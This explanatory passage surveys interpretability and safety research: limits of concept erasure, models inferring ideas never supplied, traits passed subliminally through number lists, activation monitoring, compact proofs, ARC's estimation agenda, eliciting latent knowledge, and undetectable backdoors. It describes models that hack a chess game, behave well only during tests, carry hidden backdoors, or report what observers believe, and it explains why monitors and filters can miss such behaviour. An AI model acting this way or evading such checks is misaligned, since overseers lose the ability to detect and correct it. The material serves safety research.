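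The guarantee also depends on which inputs were averaged. If someone sends the network only inputs for which *a* = 1, the signs agree exactly when *b* = 1, and a linear classifier can read the concept perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts the LEACE guarantee, which concerns the averages over all inputs, with a stricter condition that must hold within each category of a task. The stricter condition covers only the categories that someone has listed, but users of an open-ended system can send it anything.

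### What complete erasure costs

A stronger kind of erasure makes the activations statistically independent of the concept, so no decoder can recover it from them. In the example with two signs, this necessarily destroys other information, because if both *a* and *b* can still be recovered, so can the concept, which is their product. Replacing *b* with a coin toss hides the concept completely and leaves *a* intact, but the network loses every ability that needs *b*.

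Researchers have found the same trade-off with real data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that hiding a concept well often requires neutralising a large part of the activation space. Beyond a certain point, removing more dimensions hid the concept only slightly better and considerably damaged what remained. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase a concept gradually and measure how much useful information remains at each step. More capable models lost less because they separate concepts better.

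*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows which information concept erasure damages. The researchers tracked three quantities and made one of them increasingly dependent on the unwanted concept. After erasure, the concept could never be predicted better than chance, and the two independent quantities could still be read almost perfectly. The third became harder to recover the more it depended on the concept, because preserving all of it would have made the concept recoverable too.

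An agent that can't represent its owner as easy to trick would therefore probably be worse at related tasks, such as noticing that the owner has misread an offer. These experiments also test erasure by checking whether particular classifiers can find the concept, which doesn't prove that no classifier could.

### Deriving what nobody supplied

Even if an idea is erased perfectly, a system that reasons well may derive it again from other ideas it still has. For example, a mathematician who must not know whether 333 is prime can still find out by multiplying 3 by 111.

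*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must know nothing about tigers. In the paper's simplified world, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose developers remove "tiger" perfectly, leaving a model that nobody could distinguish from one that never learned the concept. A user can still describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can then reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developers would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would no longer understand zebras.

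Shumailov and colleagues illustrate their argument with only a toy example, but a year later the biology test with abstracts in the prompt confirmed its main prediction. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. In the toy example, the filter would have to recognise tigers however they were described.

Nobody has to supply a definition if the other facts determine it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which is, for example, 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. One distance puts the place on a circle around Sydney, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually settles which is right. Together, the distances imply that City 50337 is Paris, although no single document contains that fact. To make the task harder, the researchers added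 noise and used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris.

They then asked the model which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. Without distances in the prompt or written reasoning, it answered correctly more often than the baseline the researchers used to rule out lucky guesses. Other models learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or could state a function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better on every task where the researchers compared the two, which suggests that the problem grows as models improve.

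Later work found related inferences about a model's own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned from examples to choose the risky option and could then report that they were risky. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it act in general as if it lived in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

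Data filtering is difficult because each document can be harmless by itself. To be certain that a model will never infer a particular idea, developers would have to know everything that follows from the documents they keep, separately and together, and which of those inferences the model can make.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A careful reader could have found the answer in the Paris experiment's data, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where a reader would find nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete any reply that contains anything except numbers, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student to name its favourite animal. It often names the cat.

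Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects what it says about animals. Because different models represent concepts in different directions, Blank and colleagues expect the effect only when teacher and student are the same model.

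Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile product of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions at the start of each conversation. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, and in 13% when the researchers left them out.

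*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect even when all the weights were trained, and between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. But it was usually much weaker between different models. Among the students that beat every control in one set of small models, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap after training students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent.

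Traits other than a preference for animals can also pass this way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by hacking the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

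*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing a teacher model's written reasoning didn't reliably both block the trait and preserve what the student model was supposed to learn.

The students in the cat experiments already knew what cats are, so training on the numbers gave them a preference rather than a new concept. A developer worried about a bad motive could refuse training data from any model that might have that motive, which is more promising than searching the data for signs of it. But this requires knowing where the data came from and what motives its source had. A filter that only checks the text can't show that training on it is safe.

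### Watching for the idea as it forms

If developers can't keep an idea out, they could monitor the activations and intervene, but only once the idea has appeared. A monitor on actions can block a request before anything carries it out, but there is no such gap between a thought and the activations that constitute it. Even a perfect decoder that checks the activations after every layer would detect X only when the current state counts as thinking X, and by then "the agent never thinks X" is already false.

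The decoder could react earlier, to states that might lead to X. To guarantee that X never occurs, it would have to catch every state from which the next step could produce X, much as a shield blocks a robot before a crash becomes unavoidable. But someone would have to work out all those states for a neural network with billions of weights. The rule would also forbid much useful thinking, since an agent that has just read an order history is one step away from many conclusions about the owner.

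Running a copy of the agent first to find out whether it would think X doesn't help either, because if it would, the copy will have thought X.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning usually gives an even later warning. According to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), reasoning models often reach an answer long before they write it down.

A monitor on activations can halt the agent before it acts on a thought, and delete the state so that the thought doesn't influence later steps. That is enough for an owner worried about fraud, provided the monitor's decoder misses nothing. If the worry is that an AI might simulate a suffering person, an early alarm could keep the simulation short but couldn't prevent it from starting. To rule out the simulation entirely, someone would have to show from the network's weights, before it runs, that no input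 leads to such a state.

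## Proving facts about a trained network's inner workings

A verifier can check for forbidden states by calculating bounds through a network layer by layer, but in large networks the bounds soon become too loose to prove anything. Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead study a network's weights to identify the algorithm it has learned. If they succeed, a proof could follow the steps of that algorithm, much as a proof about ordinary software follows its functions.

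### Proofs about picking the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small single-layer transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer has to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers get 99.92% of all possible lists right.

The networks learned a simple algorithm. Each network gives every number in the list a weight, called attention, and copies the numbers in proportion to their attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 10, 40, 12, 38, the 40 therefore gets almost 12 times as much attention as the 38, and the network outputs 40.

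There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 17 million, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them. Knowing the network's algorithm makes shorter proofs possible. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network gives the right answer for certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also do so for the lists that mix those numbers. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so they group all numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case in that group. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, four of which appear in the table.

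| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the network on every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers are enough | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Attention also depends almost entirely on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cruder method, like interval bounds, takes the worst case of each part of a sum separately, even when the parts depend on the same number.

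Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other means.

Understanding a network can yield proofs, including proofs of facts about its inner workings, such as how attention grows with size. But these proofs concern average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 lists, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. The method would also work for a requirement such as "never output 7 when the list contains a 9", but the bound would have to be exactly 100%.

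### Why small errors make proofs long

No explanation fits a trained network perfectly. Suppose 100 small parts of a network remain unexplained, and each raises or lowers the score of the right answer by 0.1. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 1 in either direction. If the right answer leads by 4, the unexplained parts cancel that lead in only about one in 25,000 cases. But a proof has to allow for the case where all 100 parts lower the score, by a total of 10. To rule this out, the proof has to calculate how the parts actually combine, which makes it longer.

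Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. The attention depends on a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately, without multiplying them, takes less computation, but the proof then has to allow for the separate errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

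Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability research wouldn't always lead to shorter proofs.

### Attempts on language models

The first compact proofs had to be designed by hand for each kind of network, which is infeasible for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate them automatically, at least in principle. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in many layers as a combination of a few shared features. The proof bounds the error between this description and the real activations. Each layer can multiply the error from earlier layers by as much as it can multiply any difference between two inputs, and it also adds an error of its own. If every layer could double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten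 layers.

The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. They obtained a useful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features usually affect the same unit. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. They raised this to 80% by changing how they trained the crosscoder, but this made its description of the activations about 20% less accurate.

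*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes an observation about attention in one sentence, for example that certain words receive the most, and proves that it still holds under any sufficiently small change to the sentence.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether the features researchers read from language models are reliable. According to the paper, methods for tracing the active parts of the actual model don't yet scale to frontier models, so researchers train a simpler network to imitate part of the model and label its features. In one example, the most active features for a request were about cultivating a pathogen. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the most active features to ones about workplace culture, although the request still meant the same. A safety auditor who relied on the labels would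 have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

Ladner and Althoff found this kind of instability in five families of open models, the largest with 2 billion parameters. In the worst layer of GPT-2, fewer than half of the 20 most active features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about two remained after a full paraphrase. In the worst layer of one imitation network for Gemma 2, the largest model, about 15 remained after a synonym replacement and 10 after a paraphrase.

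They also used a verifier to bound the difference between the model and its imitation across all combinations of synonyms. The difference grew in later layers. Training one of GPT-2's imitation networks with the verifier's help cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed active. This is partly due to the model itself, since a single synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. The verifier also can't track a range of inputs through the whole model. Each proof starts from a range built around activations observed at one layer, so it doesn't prove that every allowed sentence produces activations within that range.

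*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that when researchers copy activations from one run into another, the result can depend on how they altered the input and which score they measured. A proof based on such a result has to specify both choices, just as a claim about a thought has to specify the decoder used to read it.

### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also funded the work on compact proofs, is looking for arguments that don't have to assume the worst case. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced these "heuristic arguments" in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument gives an estimate that treats quantities as independent, and the estimate is revised when someone notices a reason they are related.

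The paper's main example is estimating how often *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime, as 11 and 13 are. Such pairs are called twin primes. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime.

- If they are independent: 1/13.8 × 1/13.8 ≈ 1/190
- If we notice that both are odd or both are even: 1/2 × 1/6.9 × 1/6.9 ≈ 1/95

In the second line, 1/2 is the chance that *n* is odd, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general. Accounting for multiples of 3 changes the estimate to about 1/127. Doing the same for all the remaining primes gives about 1/145, the figure the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts.

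The first estimate was the best available until someone noticed the connection, but it was off by about a quarter. A sound bound never needs this kind of correction. For the network with 100 unexplained parts, a heuristic argument would give the chance of failure as 1 in 25,000, but that estimate would be wrong if some overlooked connection made the parts push the same way.

ARC wants to use such arguments to estimate how a network behaves on untried inputs. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If 530 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 53%. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a different estimator. It presumes that the share is 50% and that checking one number gives no information about the others, so the 1,000 checks change the estimate only for the numbers checked.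 The overall estimate stays within a ten-millionth of 50%.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Such estimates would be valuable for assessing a model that behaves well only during tests, since its good test results wouldn't count as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind this research. The conjecture is roughly that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

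In May 2026, ARC's researchers showed that this is true for certain networks with random weights. Their method calculates the likely distribution of activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

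*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that, given a record of how a network got its weights, a mechanistic estimator can match any other method. If this is true, it would be possible to predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

Trained networks are much harder to analyze, because training creates connections that the presumption of independence misses. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks meant to show this difficulty. Networks in one family find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. It has put substantial effort into one with 432, and would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC's executive director estimates in *Returning to ARC* that it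 has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

### Estimating very rare outputs

One use for such estimates is to find out how often a model does something too rare to appear in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the quantity as

Pr[M(x) = t], for x drawn from 𝒟

where M is the model, 𝒟 is a specified distribution of inputs and *t* is a particular output fragment. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose fragments that appear between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They measured the true frequencies with 4.3 billion runs and allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

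One kind of method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that are likely to produce *t*, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely than normal, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success.

The other kind records the model's final activations on a sample of inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce *t*.

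Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it has to find at least one input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search would find an input with a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate if we treat the hash as random. A model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret code presents a similar problem.

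*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the method based on independence tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and language models have occasional extreme activations. The paper's method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short and uses a model of typical activations to generate new variations on the rest.

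The new method was more accurate than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer transformers, and about equally accurate on the two-layer one. But the older method can be the better choice when underestimates are much more harmful than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate. The new method's estimates are also only as good as its model of typical activations.

All these experiments concern small models and a single fragment of output, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about involves long texts and plans. ARC's method for random networks sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation. The method doesn't work on trained networks yet.

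Someone with a decoder for a forbidden thought could use these methods to estimate how often the decoder returns 1, but not to guarantee that it never does.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Asking the model would be simpler than analysing its weights if we could train it to answer honestly. ARC uses the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what an observer would believe.

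Suppose a model guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. We train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" by giving it the correct answers in cases that people can check. The model could learn to report what its internal state represents about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the video would conclude. Both methods give the same answers throughout training. Then a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The model's internal state may represent that the diamond is gone, but if the model has learned to predict the observer's conclusion, it will still answer "yes".

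More training examples don't help if people can label only the cases they understand. A probe trained on the same labels has the same problem, since it may detect what people would believe instead of what the model has computed. Written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models compute.

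ARC has hoped to solve the problem by detecting unusual mechanisms. During training, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If we understood that mechanism, we could raise an alarm when something else, such as a photograph, led to the same prediction. The ARC researcher who described the agenda says that nobody has managed to turn this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

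### What no efficient method can find

Several theorems show that working out how a network produces its behaviour can be extremely hard, even with access to all its weights. One group concerns the search for circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. A network with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so checking them all is impossible. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that many versions of this search are intractable under standard complexity assumptions, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. They also found less demanding versions that efficient algorithms can solve.

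These results concern the worst case among simple layered networks and don't show that networks produced by ordinary training are hard to analyze. Some researchers are working on tools that find circuits with provable guarantees, which is the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

A malicious builder can make detection much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove two theorems about backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a classifier give a chosen answer. Both rest on standard cryptographic assumptions:

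- A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm that can only run the classifier will detect it.
- For certain training methods that use random features, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with the weights and training data. The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

The second theorem implies that an efficient checker must approve honest and backdoored networks about equally often when they are trained in one of these ways, because it can't distinguish them. A sound checker would therefore have to reject nearly all the honest networks too. The theorem doesn't apply if the checker has reliable evidence of where the random numbers came from. Ordinary training is not known to produce backdoors like these by accident.

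In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) show that, under cryptographic assumptions, attackers can write harmful prompts for some language models that no efficient external filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is intractable. These results concern particular models facing attackers and don't establish that filters fail for every model in use. They also don't affect simple limits on actions, such as a budget check.

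ARC considers obfuscation the most serious obstacle. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that efficient analysis of its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If someone rewrote a network this way, examining its weights would be no better than testing it. ARC therefore plans to watch a network throughout training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. A developer could do this for its own models, but a customer with only the finished weights could not. ARC's researcher also concedes that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn such structure into a better estimate.
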